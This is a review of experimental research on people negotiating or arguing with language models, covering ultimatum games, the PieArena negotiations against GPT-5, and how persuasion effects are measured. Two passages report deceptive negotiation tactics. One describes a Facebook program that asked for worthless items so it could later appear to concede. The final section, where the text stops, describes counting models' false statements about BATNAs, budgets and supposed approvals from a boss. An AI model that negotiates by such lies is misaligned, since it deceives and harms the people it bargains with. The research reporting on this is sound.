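# Experimental evidence on people negotiating or arguing with language models

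## What these experiments measure, and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to write fluent replies to what people type. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists run experiments in which a person negotiates or argues with one. In the negotiation experiments, the two bargain over a price, a sum of money or the terms of a contract. In the persuasion experiments, the program argues for a position, and the researchers measure whether the person's opinion or behaviour changes. The language model in either kind of experiment is called the AI counterpart, and the person it tries to persuade is called the persuadee.

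Some companies already let software negotiate with customers and suppliers, so they have a practical interest in the results. But the results are easy to misread, because experiments that look alike often measure different things.

### Three questions and the comparisons they need

This research addresses three separate questions that headlines tend to merge: whether people do worse against an AI than against another person, whether they behave differently towards an AI, and whether an AI changes minds more than a human persuader does. An experiment can answer one of these without answering the others.

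To find out whether people do worse against an AI, researchers need a second group of similar people who play the same role in the same scenario against a human. Finding that the AI took 60% of the gains and the person 40% would not be enough to show this, because the split also depends on the roles. If a scenario favours buyers and the AI always buys, the AI will get more than equally skilled sellers. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students sell a property to the language model GPT-5, which took the larger part of the gains. The students who bargained with each other played a different case, so it is unknown what the sellers would have got from a human buyer.

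It is hard to isolate whether people behave differently towards an AI, because a participant who concedes little to one may simply be answering tougher offers. The comparison has to hold the other side's conduct fixed. Researchers can study choices that people make before the other side has acted, such as opening offers, compare replies to identical offers, or use the same program for every participant and vary only what they tell participants about it. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) paired laboratory participants with either another participant or an AI agent, and added a condition in which the AI's earnings could affect another participant's payment. This condition helps to separate dislike of bargaining with a machine from the belief that no person is worse off when the machine earns less.

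People can also behave differently with a computer without doing worse. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A review by Lin and Kraus (2010), *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, describes an experiment by Sanfey in which people rejected unfair offers from humans significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. In a single round, a person who accepts a computer's low offer earns more than one who rejects a human's.

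Testing how well a language model changes minds requires two comparison groups. One group hears no argument on the issue, which gives the baseline. The other hears a human argue the same side of the same issue, with similar time and similar reasons to try hard. The choice of human matters a lot, because outperforming a stranger recruited online is easier than outperforming someone who persuades for a living.

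### Measuring a bargain

Suppose a woman selling a piano has a standing offer of 400 from a dealer, and a potential buyer can get an equivalent piano elsewhere for 500. Each party's outside option is its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which is what it gets if the talks fail. The BATNA determines a party's reservation price, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. The seller's reservation price is 400 and the buyer's is 500. The prices between them form the zone of possible agreement. If the dealer had offered 520, the zone would be empty, and a sensible buyer and seller would not make a deal.

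They settle at 470. The seller is 70 better off than with the dealer and the buyer 30 better off than with the other piano, so the deal has produced a joint gain, or surplus, of 100. The surplus share is the fraction of it that one party takes:

seller's share = (price − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (470 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.70

The buyer's share is 0.30. Zhu and colleagues call this the "pie share" and define it for any kind of contract. A party's surplus is *s* = *u* − *b*, where *u* is the value of the deal to that party and *b* is the value of its BATNA. The total pie is *P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, and the first party's share is *s*₁/*P*.

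The price alone shows little about how well the seller did. With a floor of 460 instead of 400, the same sale at 470 gives the seller 10 out of 40, a share of 0.25. Experimenters can calculate this share because they assign the floors and ceilings themselves, in private instructions to each side. In a real shop, other people don't know a customer's ceiling, and often the customer doesn't either.

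When talks fail, there is no surplus to divide, so a bargainer's average share of the surplus covers only completed deals. This average overstates the performance of a bargainer who drives people away, so readers also need the deal rate to interpret it.

In the bargaining described so far, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most jobs and contracts involve several issues, which lets the parties enlarge the surplus as well as divide it. In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues describe bargaining over several issues as the de facto standard task in negotiation teaching and research. Suppose a job offer covers salary and start date. For a June start, the candidate would accept no less than 50,000 and the employer would pay no more than 62,000, so the surplus is 12,000. The candidate would accept 8,000 less to start in September, and the delay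 would cost the employer only 2,000.

| Deal | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Total | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, 56,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.50 |
| September, 53,000 | 11,000 | 7,000 | 18,000 | 0.39 |

Moving the date to September is value creation because it raises the total by 6,000. Haggling over the salary once the date is fixed only moves money from one side to the other, which is value claiming. The employer gets a smaller share of the total in the September deal but is 1,000 better off. A study that reports only shares would count this as a loss for the employer, so in negotiations over several issues the total matters as much as the split.

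A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the other side, and anchoring is the influence of an opening number on later offers and the final price. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, add an outcome besides price, the counterpart's subjective value, which is roughly how the other party feels about the deal and how it was reached. This can affect later business, since a supplier who feels cheated may sign the deal but then look for another customer.

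### Measuring a change of opinion

Opinions have no floor or ceiling price, so persuasion researchers compare groups instead. For example, 400 people might rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that their city should charge cars for entering the centre. A computer assigns them at random to two groups of 200. This randomisation means that the groups differ at the outset only by chance, whereas people who choose to discuss traffic with a chatbot may be unusual in many ways. One group talks with an AI that argues for the charge. The other group, called an active control, has a similar conversation with the same AI about an unrelated topic, in this case gardening.

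Both groups start at an average of 50. After the conversation, the first group averages 58 and the gardening group 52. The attitude shift is the difference between the groups after the conversation, here 6 percentage points. The first group rose by 8 points, but the gardening group, which served as the control, rose by 2 without hearing any argument about cars, perhaps because answering the same question twice nudges people upwards or because a pleasant chat makes them more agreeable. Comparing the two groups removes this effect from the estimate, whatever its cause.

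Chance could still have put a few more persuadable people into one group. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is

1.96 × 25 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 4.9

and the interval runs from 1.1 to 10.9. The AI probably moved opinions, but by how much is quite unclear.

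If 200 more people discuss the charge with a human persuader and end at 56, their attitude shift is 4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 8.9. The AI's shift is larger than the human's by 2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 6.9, so the experiment does not show which of them persuades better. Only the AI's own interval excludes zero, but that does not mean that the AI persuades and the human does not. Four times as many people in each group would halve the margins, and the interval around a difference of 2 points would still include zero.

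Researchers who measure many outcomes can find an impressive one by luck. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by filing a dated plan of their hypotheses and tests before collecting data. Fu and colleagues preregistered their bargaining experiment. Preregistration lets readers check whether researchers changed their hypotheses after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure a good comparison group.

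### Before language models

People negotiated with computers in experiments long before programs could hold a general conversation. Lin and Kraus reviewed the agents that researchers had tested on human opponents, going back to a program that played the board game Diplomacy about twenty years earlier. Nearly all of these agents exchanged structured offers or menu phrases rather than ordinary language. One of them, the QOAgent, had a fixed list of possible opponent types and updated its estimate of which type it faced after each offer or reply. It reached more agreements and scored higher than its human counterparts, and the two sides together gained more than pairs of humans did. Other agents did less well, including AutONA, a trading agent that at first did worse than human players because it put too little pressure on its opponents and left many negotiations incomplete. After adjustment,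 it only matched the human players.

Later platforms included more of what people do when they bargain. *IAGO* (Mell and Gratch, 2016) presented a website where a person negotiates with an animated character. Either side can make partial offers that leave some issues open, show emotions such as anger or happiness, and send messages, which the person picks from a preset list. Mell noted in *Human-Like Agents for Repeated Negotiation* that people often behave similarly, but not identically, with such agents and with human partners.

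For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a project of Facebook's AI laboratory, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a program to negotiate directly from examples of human dialogue. A few earlier agents could negotiate in free text, but they first translated each message into a formal code specific to the task. The examples were 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, worth 10 points in all, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. One version of the program learned to imitate the human messages. The toughest version also practised against a copy of the imitator. Before each message, it simulated how the rest of the conversation might go and chose the wording with the highest expected score. It sometimes began by asking for items worth nothing to it, so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them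 up.

The researchers told participants that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize that they weren't, so beliefs about machines can't have influenced the results much.

| Version, against people | Points in completed deals (program / person) | Deals reached | Points with failures as zero (program / person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.2 / 7.6 | 76.5% | 4.7 / 5.8 |
| Toughest version | 8.0 / 7.1 | 57.2% | 4.6 / 4.2 |

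The tough program outscored its human partners in completed deals, but when failed negotiations count as zero, it earned no more than the imitator. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. Lin and Kraus had reported similar frustration with programs that repeated one theoretically optimal offer. The result also depends on whom people are compared with. They scored only 0.4 points less than the tough program, but people paired with other humans in the original data averaged 6.0 points each. If that average also counts failures as zero, people scored 1.8 points lower against the program than with each other, though they were not randomly assigned to a program or a human partner.

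IBM's Project Debater, which Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) described in *An autonomous debating system*, was the landmark in persuasion. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, drew on a library of stock arguments that people had written or edited, matched likely objections to the opponent's speech, and assembled its speeches from templates. In February 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies against the debating champion Harish Natarajan before a live audience. The winner would be the side that gained more votes, but 79% of the audience favoured subsidies beforehand, so Project Debater could gain at most 21% of the audience and Natarajan 87%. Such a vote, with no control group, is a weak measure of persuasive skill.

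The developers therefore also had paid readers rate the quality of speeches on 78 topics. The system's opening speeches scored close to those of expert debaters, but significantly lower. Nobody measured whether the readers changed their minds. According to a press release on Nature Asia, the human debaters were judged to have won the competition. Slonim, in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, put the system somewhat below expert debaters on average.

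Experiments now use general-purpose language models instead of these systems, which removes the need for task-specific dialogues or a hand-edited library of arguments. A researcher describes the role, limits and goal in ordinary prose, and the same model can negotiate the sale of a house or argue about taxes. Slonim and colleagues had thought it implausible that a single neural model could handle a debate. One of the weaker systems in their comparison was a version of GPT-2, an early model in the same family as GPT-5.

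## Bargaining games with fixed rules: how people treat an AI opponent

Economists study bargaining with games that remove most of what makes real negotiations hard to analyse. Both players know the sum to be divided, the order of moves and what they lose if they fail to agree. Researchers can therefore calculate what someone who cares only about money would do, and measure how far people depart from it. Because the moves are numbers, researchers can also replace one player with an AI without changing the rules.

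### The ultimatum game

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has 10 pounds to divide, in whole pounds. A responder who cares only about money accepts an offer of 1 pound, because refusing brings nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 pound and keeps 9. This is backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. It leads to an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

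People often reject unequal offers. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants accepted 25% of offers that gave them a tenth of the money and 99% of equal splits. In a brain-scanning experiment, *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, responders rejected 44.0% of offers that gave them less than the proposer and 2.8% of the rest.

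Researchers usually interpret a costly rejection as punishment for unfairness. Offers are harder to interpret, because a proposer may give more than the minimum out of fairness or fear of rejection. People who offer less to an AI may think it deserves less, or may just expect it to accept less.

### An equilibrium in three stages

Fu and colleagues used a longer game, which Ochs and Roth had studied in 1989. Player 1 offers Player 2 part of 100 points. Player 2 can accept or make a counteroffer. Player 1 can then accept that or make a final offer. If Player 2 refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

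Delay is costly. Player 1 has a discount factor of 0.6, so a point is worth 0.6 to Player 1 at stage 2 and 0.36 at stage 3. Player 2's discount factor is 0.4, which makes a point worth 0.4 and then 0.16. For players who care only about money and accept when indifferent, backward induction gives the following solution:

1. At stage 3, Player 2 gains nothing by refusing. Player 1 offers 0 and keeps 100 points, worth 100 × 0.36 = 36.
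2. At stage 2, Player 1 can get 36 by waiting and accepts *x* points only if 0.6*x* ≥ 36. Player 2 therefore offers 60 and keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
3. At stage 1, Player 2 can get 16 by waiting. Player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

For discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, the counteroffer is 100δ₁ and the opening offer is 100δ₂(1 − δ₁). Player 1 does so well because Player 1 loses less from delay and makes the last offer.

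### People against GPT-5.4 in Osaka

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues brought 78 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Osaka. They assigned 26 to each of three treatments. Everyone played ten rounds, with a random role and, in the human treatment, a random new partner each time. The computer picked one round for payment, at 40 yen per point.

In one treatment, people bargained with each other. In a second, they bargained with the language model GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's payment. In a third, they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could affect a person's payment, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid based on the points that an AI in the same role had earned from somebody else. The model was given the rules and told to earn as many points as possible, but was not given a strategy. It had access to earlier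 stages of the current round but not to earlier rounds.

| | Human opponent | AI, no beneficiary | AI, possible beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's mean opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers (below 50) that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| People's mean payoff as Player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's mean payoff as Player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

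People offered the AI less than they offered each other, even when somebody else might receive the AI's earnings. As responders, they accepted unfair offers from the AI about as often as from people, but almost always accepted them when somebody else might receive the AI's earnings. Almost nobody offered any opponent as little as 16 points, the equilibrium offer.

Because the sample is small, the choice of statistical test matters. Each participant decided about five times in each role, but Fu and colleagues compared acceptance rates using Fisher's exact test, which treats every decision as if it came from a different person. People rejected 18 unfair offers from the AI without a beneficiary and 3 from the AI with one, and a few stubborn participants could account for most of the 18. The test gives a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if the beneficiary made no difference, a gap at least this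 large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The paper's regressions group the choices by participant, which allows for one person's decisions being related, and there the beneficiary effect is significant only at the 5% level.

The evidence that people offered less to the AI is stronger. The same kind of regression estimates the gap at 3.8 points, with a standard error of 1.4, significant at the 1% level. But it doesn't account for the same 26 people repeatedly meeting each other in the human treatment, which means one harsh player could have changed how several others behaved in later rounds.

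People who moved first earned about 5 points more against GPT-5.4 than against other people. Those who moved second earned 1.3 points less on average, a significant difference in a simple rank test. In a regression that groups choices by participant, the difference is only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so there is no good evidence that the AI took more from second movers than people did.

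### How the AI bargained

Without a beneficiary, GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds, far above the equilibrium offer of 16 and close to what people offered. Fu and colleagues later asked the model for 260 more opening offers with reasons, and it chose 40 in 75% of cases and 16 in 10%. It mostly cited the losses from delay and rarely mentioned fairness. In one explanation, it said that a responder who refused could get at most 16, the value of all 100 points at stage 3. It overlooked stage 2, where the responder makes the offer and could in principle get up to 40. In equilibrium, refusing is also worth 16 to the responder, but only because the responder would keep 40 points at stage 2, and those points would have lost 60% of their value.

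After refusing a person's opening offer, the AI offered an average of 58 points, or 59 with a beneficiary. This is close to the 60 points that backward induction recommends to a purely selfish player, although Fu and colleagues describe the AI as more generous than the people. People who refused the AI's opening offer countered with an average of only 19. These counteroffers were unrealistic, because 19 points at stage 2 are worth less than 12 to Player 1, who could hope for up to 36 by refusing. Between people, the average counteroffer was 27, and 11 of the 15 rounds that went past the first stage ended with no deal.

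The AI departed further from equilibrium when it refused offers. A player who cares only about money accepts any opening offer of 16 or more, but the AI turned down about 16% of people's opening offers. In a separate test with the same instructions, it accepted 30% of offers of 24 points, 62% of offers of 30 and 98% of offers of 38. If the AI refuses 30 and the other player accepts its counterproposal of 60, it ends up with 16, which is 14 points less than it was offered. If a person did this, researchers would probably call it punishment for unfairness, but GPT-5.4 may simply have reproduced a pattern that is common in human writing about such games.

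### Why people offer an AI less

These acceptance rates suggest that people may have had a financial reason to offer the AI less. A person who offers 30 points keeps 70 if the AI accepts. If it refuses and proposes 60, the person can accept and receive 36. The expected payoff is

0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36 ≈ 57.

The same calculation gives about 61 for an offer of either 34 or 38. Above 39, the AI accepts almost everything, so higher offers just give points away. The average offer of 38.2 was therefore close to the most profitable one. Participants didn't see these acceptance rates, though they could have learned something about them over ten rounds. Their offers fell by about a point per round, but this trend didn't clearly differ between human and AI opponents.

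People may also have offered the AI less because nobody was losing any money. The beneficiary treatment was meant to test this, but it had too few participants to give a clear answer. In the regression, a beneficiary raised offers by an estimated 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.0 to 3.5. That range includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as the gap between offers to human and AI opponents.

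In a much larger experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people in Britain play five economic games, including the ultimatum game. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for a real participant, who received the resulting payoff. In four of the six treatments, participants made one choice that applied if their partner decided in person and another that applied if ChatGPT decided for the partner. Participants got no feedback between games, so they could not learn how ChatGPT played.

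Proposers offered an average of 4.81 out of 10 units when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. The gap is 2.8% of the sum, similar to the 3.5 points out of 100 in Osaka. A person received the money in both cases, so the belief that a machine's earnings benefit nobody cannot explain the gap. Participants reported caring less about equality when ChatGPT decided, which suggests that fairness played some part. They may also have guessed, correctly, that ChatGPT would accept lower offers than people do.

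*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied the effect of the AI label alone. The 2,234 participants, all in the United States, bargained in groups of three, where any two or all three players could agree on how to divide 12 points. Humans made every decision, but each player appeared to the others as either "Human" or "AI", without knowing their own label. In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round than those presented as human (£0.725 against £0.879).

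The players labelled AI joined slightly fewer agreements, 83.5% against 88.2%, but most of the gap in earnings came from smaller payoffs in the agreements they did join. They also received lower opening offers. After accounting for group make-up, Godazgar and colleagues estimated that players offered 0.73 fewer points to an opponent labelled AI, about 6% of the total and roughly twice the gap in the other two experiments. The opportunity to compare partners may have contributed, since the gap was about 0.80 points when a proposer faced one opponent of each label, and 0.49 between proposers who faced two humans and those who faced two AIs.

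The instructions told some groups that the AI was a delegate acting for a human and others that it was independent. The payoff gap was £0.148 per round with the delegate and £0.160 with the independent AI. The experiment was not quite precise enough to rule out a difference of the size Godazgar and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. Still, neither their results nor those of Dvorak and colleagues suggest that telling proposers about a human beneficiary removes the penalty.

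### Do people reject unfair offers from an AI more often?

The evidence on responders is less consistent. In the Sanfey experiment that Lin and Kraus describe, people rejected fewer unfair offers from a computer than from humans. In the Osaka experiment, people rejected about the same share from each. Dvorak and colleagues asked responders for the lowest offer they would accept, and the average was slightly higher for ChatGPT (4.17) than for humans (4.12). *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) used a 21-round ultimatum game. Participants were more likely to reject an offer that disadvantaged them if it came from an AI rather than a human, but less likely to reject one that favoured them.

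Some of this disagreement may only reflect sample size. The difference in the Dvorak experiment is half a percent of the sum, and it reached significance because almost 2,000 people answered. Fu and colleagues could not have detected a difference that small, because even if each decision in Osaka had come from a different person, the margin of error for the difference in rejection rates would have been about 9 percentage points either way. The results of Borthakur and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the older finding that people are more tolerant of computers.

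Repeated play does not explain the conflicting results. Borthakur's participants played 21 rounds and rejected the AI's unfair offers more often. The Osaka participants played ten, and in the last five they were less likely to reject unfair offers from the AI than from people, though by then they rejected few offers. According to Fu and colleagues, people in a one-shot experiment, *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), generally did not distinguish strongly between human and algorithmic opponents.

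Who receives the AI's money can clearly matter, but it does not explain all the results. In Osaka, the possibility that a person would receive the AI's money raised acceptance of unfair offers from 86.0% to 97.6%. People refused less often even though refusing cost them less on average than in the other AI treatment, because their own points counted only half the time. They may have wanted to spare the beneficiary a loss, or hoped that other participants would do the same for them. Ozkes and colleagues also found that people were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. In the Dvorak experiment, however, a person always received the AI's share, and responders were still slightly stricter with ChatGPT than with a human proposer.

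In Osaka, the beneficiaries had no part in the offer and no choice about having an AI earn points for them. In some of the Dvorak treatments, the beneficiary had chosen to let ChatGPT decide, so a responder could blame that person for delegating. This might explain the stricter responses, but the average also includes cases in which a random draw put ChatGPT in charge.

The studies also differed in what participants knew. Dvorak and colleagues asked the same people to set one limit for a human and another for ChatGPT, which draws attention to the distinction, whereas participants in Osaka met only one kind of opponent. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, but left them to work out that this applied to everyone, so a generous offer to the AI could raise another person's pay. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known this, but 15 said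 it had not affected their decisions much.

The offers themselves may matter more than any of this. GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40 points, which is only mildly unfair, and the rules made refusal unattractive. A responder who rejected 40 could get at most 100 × 0.4 = 40 at the next stage, and only if the AI agreed to take nothing. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a responder may be offered only 10 or 20, which is more reason for anger, and can punish the proposer more effectively because rejection leaves both sides with nothing. The reported feelings fit this explanation. Participants in Osaka felt less anger and disappointment towards the AI than towards human opponents, whereas Borthakur's participants felt worse after a disadvantageous offer from the AI. A better test would present the same range of offers as coming from either a human or an AI, and separately vary who receives the proposer's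 share.

Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022), in *For What It's Worth*, studied whether people want to bargain with an AI. According to Fu and colleagues, many responders preferred a human opponent even when that choice cost them money. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it shows an aversion to AI systems in general, not to language models specifically. This aversion is also a problem for the other experiments, because if people can choose their opponent, those who object most to an AI may never receive an offer from one. The people who remain will look more tolerant than the public.

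### What fixed rules leave out

These games hardly use a language model's main ability, which is to produce language. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 sent participants only numbers and decisions to accept or refuse. It could not explain an offer, appeal to fairness or make a promise, and the participants could not challenge it. The format can change who does better. Fu and colleagues describe a supply-chain experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which AI suppliers generally did about as well as human ones, but got higher wholesale prices when the human retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

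Both players also know the total and how quickly it loses value, so a short calculation gives the equilibrium. In a sale, neither side usually knows the other's reservation price, so each has to infer it from offers and may try to hide its own. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a paid game with some of this uncertainty. Each player holds coloured chips whose values only that player knows, and people, language models and simpler statistical programs can all play under the same conditions.

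Bargaining over points is also simpler than bargaining over goods. A person who accepts 40 points does not have to worry about quality or delivery, and cannot trade a lower price for an earlier date. Players also have no outside option, since both get zero if they fail to agree, whereas a shopper who dislikes bargaining with a machine may be able to buy the same thing elsewhere.

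## Free-form negotiations: who gets the better deal

In free-form negotiations, people and language models can ask what matters to the other side, bluff about other offers and give way on one issue in return for another. Such negotiations are closer to the work that companies would give an AI negotiator. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues tested business students against GPT-5 in two such negotiations. GPT-5 took clearly more than half of the surplus when it bought a property from them, but not when the two sides negotiated a job offer.

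### Selling a property to GPT-5

The property sale, called Main Street, took place in the last lecture of a negotiation course. Students always played the seller and GPT-5 the buyer, and the students knew they were dealing with an AI. Each side had private instructions that included its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). The two sides could exchange messages for up to six rounds. To close a deal, one side sent the terms in a fixed format and the other confirmed them. Of the 89 sessions, 82 (92.1%) ended in a deal.

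In about half of the sessions, GPT-5 had scaffolding, which is extra software that structures how a model works. Before each message, the scaffolding had GPT-5 write two private notes. One summarised the offers so far and what the student seemed to care about most. The other set a goal for the next message, chose tactics and drafted an offer. A computer randomly assigned the scaffolding and who had to speak first. For the main analysis, Zhu and colleagues randomly drew 68 of the 82 deals, 17 for each combination of speaking order and scaffolding.

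| | Property sale, GPT-5 alone | Property sale, with scaffolding | Job offer, with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals analysed | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| Students' mean surplus | 83,721 dollars | 75,176 dollars | 28,388 points |
| GPT-5's mean surplus | 116,279 dollars | 124,824 dollars | 22,682 points |
| Students' surplus share | 41.9% | 37.6% | 53.8% |
| p-value for the difference in surplus | 0.019 | below 0.0001 | 0.27 |

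The two price limits in the property sale were $200,000 apart, so every deal divided the same surplus. Across the 68 deals, the students got 39.7% of it (95% confidence interval 35.5% to 44.2%) and GPT-5 got the other 60.3%.

GPT-5 earned $8,545 more on average with scaffolding than without it, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). A rough interval based on the spread of the results runs from −$9,000 to $26,000. GPT-5 beat an even split by $16,279 without scaffolding, so the scaffolding may have made no difference or may have more than doubled that margin.

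These averages leave out the seven sessions that ended without a deal. If those sessions count as zero and the 68 deals are typical of all 82, students earned about $73,000 per session and GPT-5 about $111,000. GPT-5 got its larger share without losing many deals, unlike the toughest version of Facebook's negotiating program.

### Did the AI win, or did the buyer?

The students got less than GPT-5 in the property sale, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain some or all of the gap.

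Other data from *PieArena* suggest that roles can matter this much. Zhu and colleagues also had 13 language models haggle with each other in a case called Service Quote, where a homeowner and a contractor negotiate the price of a job. They then fitted a statistical model that separates skill from role. Leaving aside who speaks first, the expected surplus share of the side in role 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂ + φ))),

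where θ₁ and θ₂ are the skills of the two models and φ is the advantage of role 1. For Service Quote without scaffolding, the estimate of φ is 0.477. If both models are equally skilled, θ₁ − θ₂ is zero and the expected share is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.477)), or about 0.62. One role therefore gets 62% and the other 38% without any difference in skill, which is about as uneven as the split between GPT-5 and the students.

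The property sale may have been more balanced, because Service Quote is a different case and people may respond to roles differently from language models. Still, buying may be the easier role for an AI. According to Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Hasija and Castillo (2025) found that AI agents did better as buyers than as suppliers, because of anchoring.

How much the students lost by facing an AI therefore depends on what they would have got from a student buyer, which nobody measured. If students would have split the surplus evenly with each other, selling to GPT-5 cost them about $20,600 on average, or 10 percentage points of the surplus. If student buyers would also have taken 60%, it cost them nothing, and if student buyers would have taken only 40%, it cost them about $40,600.

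### Negotiating a job offer

The job-offer case, Hire Talent, largely avoids this problem. It had seven issues, including pay, start date and location, and a computer randomly assigned each student to be the recruiter or the candidate. Students negotiated with GPT-5 at home as part of their final assignment, and GPT-5 always had the scaffolding. Of the 55 sessions, 51 ended in a deal (92.7%). Zhu and colleagues analysed 40 of these, 20 with the student as recruiter and 20 with the student as candidate.

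In a deal between two students, their surplus shares add up to 100%. Students who negotiate with each other therefore average exactly 50%, even if one role is much easier, which provides a human baseline without extra sessions. Against GPT-5, the students averaged 53.8%, with an interval from 44.5% to 62.9%. (This is the average of the shares in the individual deals, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the average points.) The estimate favours the students, but the interval extends below 50%, so they could also have done somewhat worse against GPT-5 than against each other.

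Zhu and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference. "Medium" is a statistical label, and such a difference would be large in practice. An experiment with 40 deals has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.465 standard deviations. Based on the reported figures, this is about 14,000 of the 51,000 points available in an average deal, or a split of 64 to 36. The experiment could easily have missed a gap like the one in the property sale, which was 60 to 40. The paper also reports a Bayes factor of about 3, which is fairly weak support for equality. It means that the results are three times as likely if the two sides are equally good as under the alternative assumed in the analysis.

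The students may have done better than in the property sale for reasons other than having several issues to trade. Just before the assignment, they had been taught how to trade concessions across issues, which the case required. They also worked at home rather than in a lecture hall, and only half of them had the role that GPT-5's opponents might find harder. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally do as well as a language model when there are several issues to trade.

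The incentives may have affected both results. Students could win 200 dollars in a lottery for completed deals, which rewarded them for reaching an agreement but not for getting a good one. A seller who cared mainly about the lottery would accept a low price. Zhu and colleagues point out that students had to analyse their own performance in a graded course and expected individual feedback on it. They also cite a review of 74 experiments by Camerer and Hogarth (1999), which found that paying people for performance made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover negotiations in which people could lose 20,000 dollars of their own money. Someone with that much at stake might prepare for longer, wait for another buyer or hire an agent.

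The students are at least a demanding comparison group. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which students with negotiation training beat untrained students and did not do significantly worse than professionals. People without training might have lost more to GPT-5.

### How much the two sides gain together

*PieArena* includes negotiations between people, but for a different purpose and in a different case, SnyderMed, a job offer similar to Hire Talent. In SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students negotiated with each other and reported their final terms. On average, they reached 0.874 of the largest possible joint surplus (standard deviation 0.085). This figure measures how much value the pairs created, not how they divided it.

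The figure can't serve as a baseline for the property sale, because the total there was fixed and only the split could vary. It also doesn't show whether students created more value with GPT-5 than with each other in Hire Talent, because the two job offers are separate cases with their own scoring. Testing that would require some students to negotiate Hire Talent with a classmate.

Zhu and colleagues instead compared the 23 pairs of students with pairs of language models. They had two copies of the same model negotiate SnyderMed 20 times. Without scaffolding, three of the 13 models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) created significantly more value than the students, and six created significantly less. With scaffolding, five did significantly better and none did significantly worse. They conclude that scaffolding removes the poor results of weaker models.

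That conclusion depends on counting only completed deals. Some models reached fewer valid agreements with scaffolding, and a failed negotiation creates no value, so failures count as zero in the last column below.

| Model and condition | Deals out of 20 | Joint surplus in completed deals | With failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 19 | 0.960 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 with scaffolding | 19 | 0.970 | 0.92 |
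| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 19 | 0.800 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with scaffolding | 20 | 0.903 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 alone | 19 | 0.854 | 0.81 |
| Grok-3 with scaffolding | 15 | 0.962 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 20 | 0.754 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with scaffolding | 12 | 0.860 | 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 improved, but Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash created less value overall than before because they made fewer deals, even though those deals were better. These differences are imprecise, with 20 negotiations per condition, but a company that compared models only by their average for completed deals could easily choose the wrong one.

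### False statements

A negotiator can also get a better deal by lying, for example by inventing a rival offer. Zhu and colleagues measured how often language models lied when negotiating with each other. They gave GPT-5 the transcripts and both sides' private instructions, without naming the models, and had it count false statements of fact. These included lies about a side's own BATNA or budget, invented approvals from a boss, and wrong claims about the rules. Vague remarks, such as saying the budget was tight, did not count.

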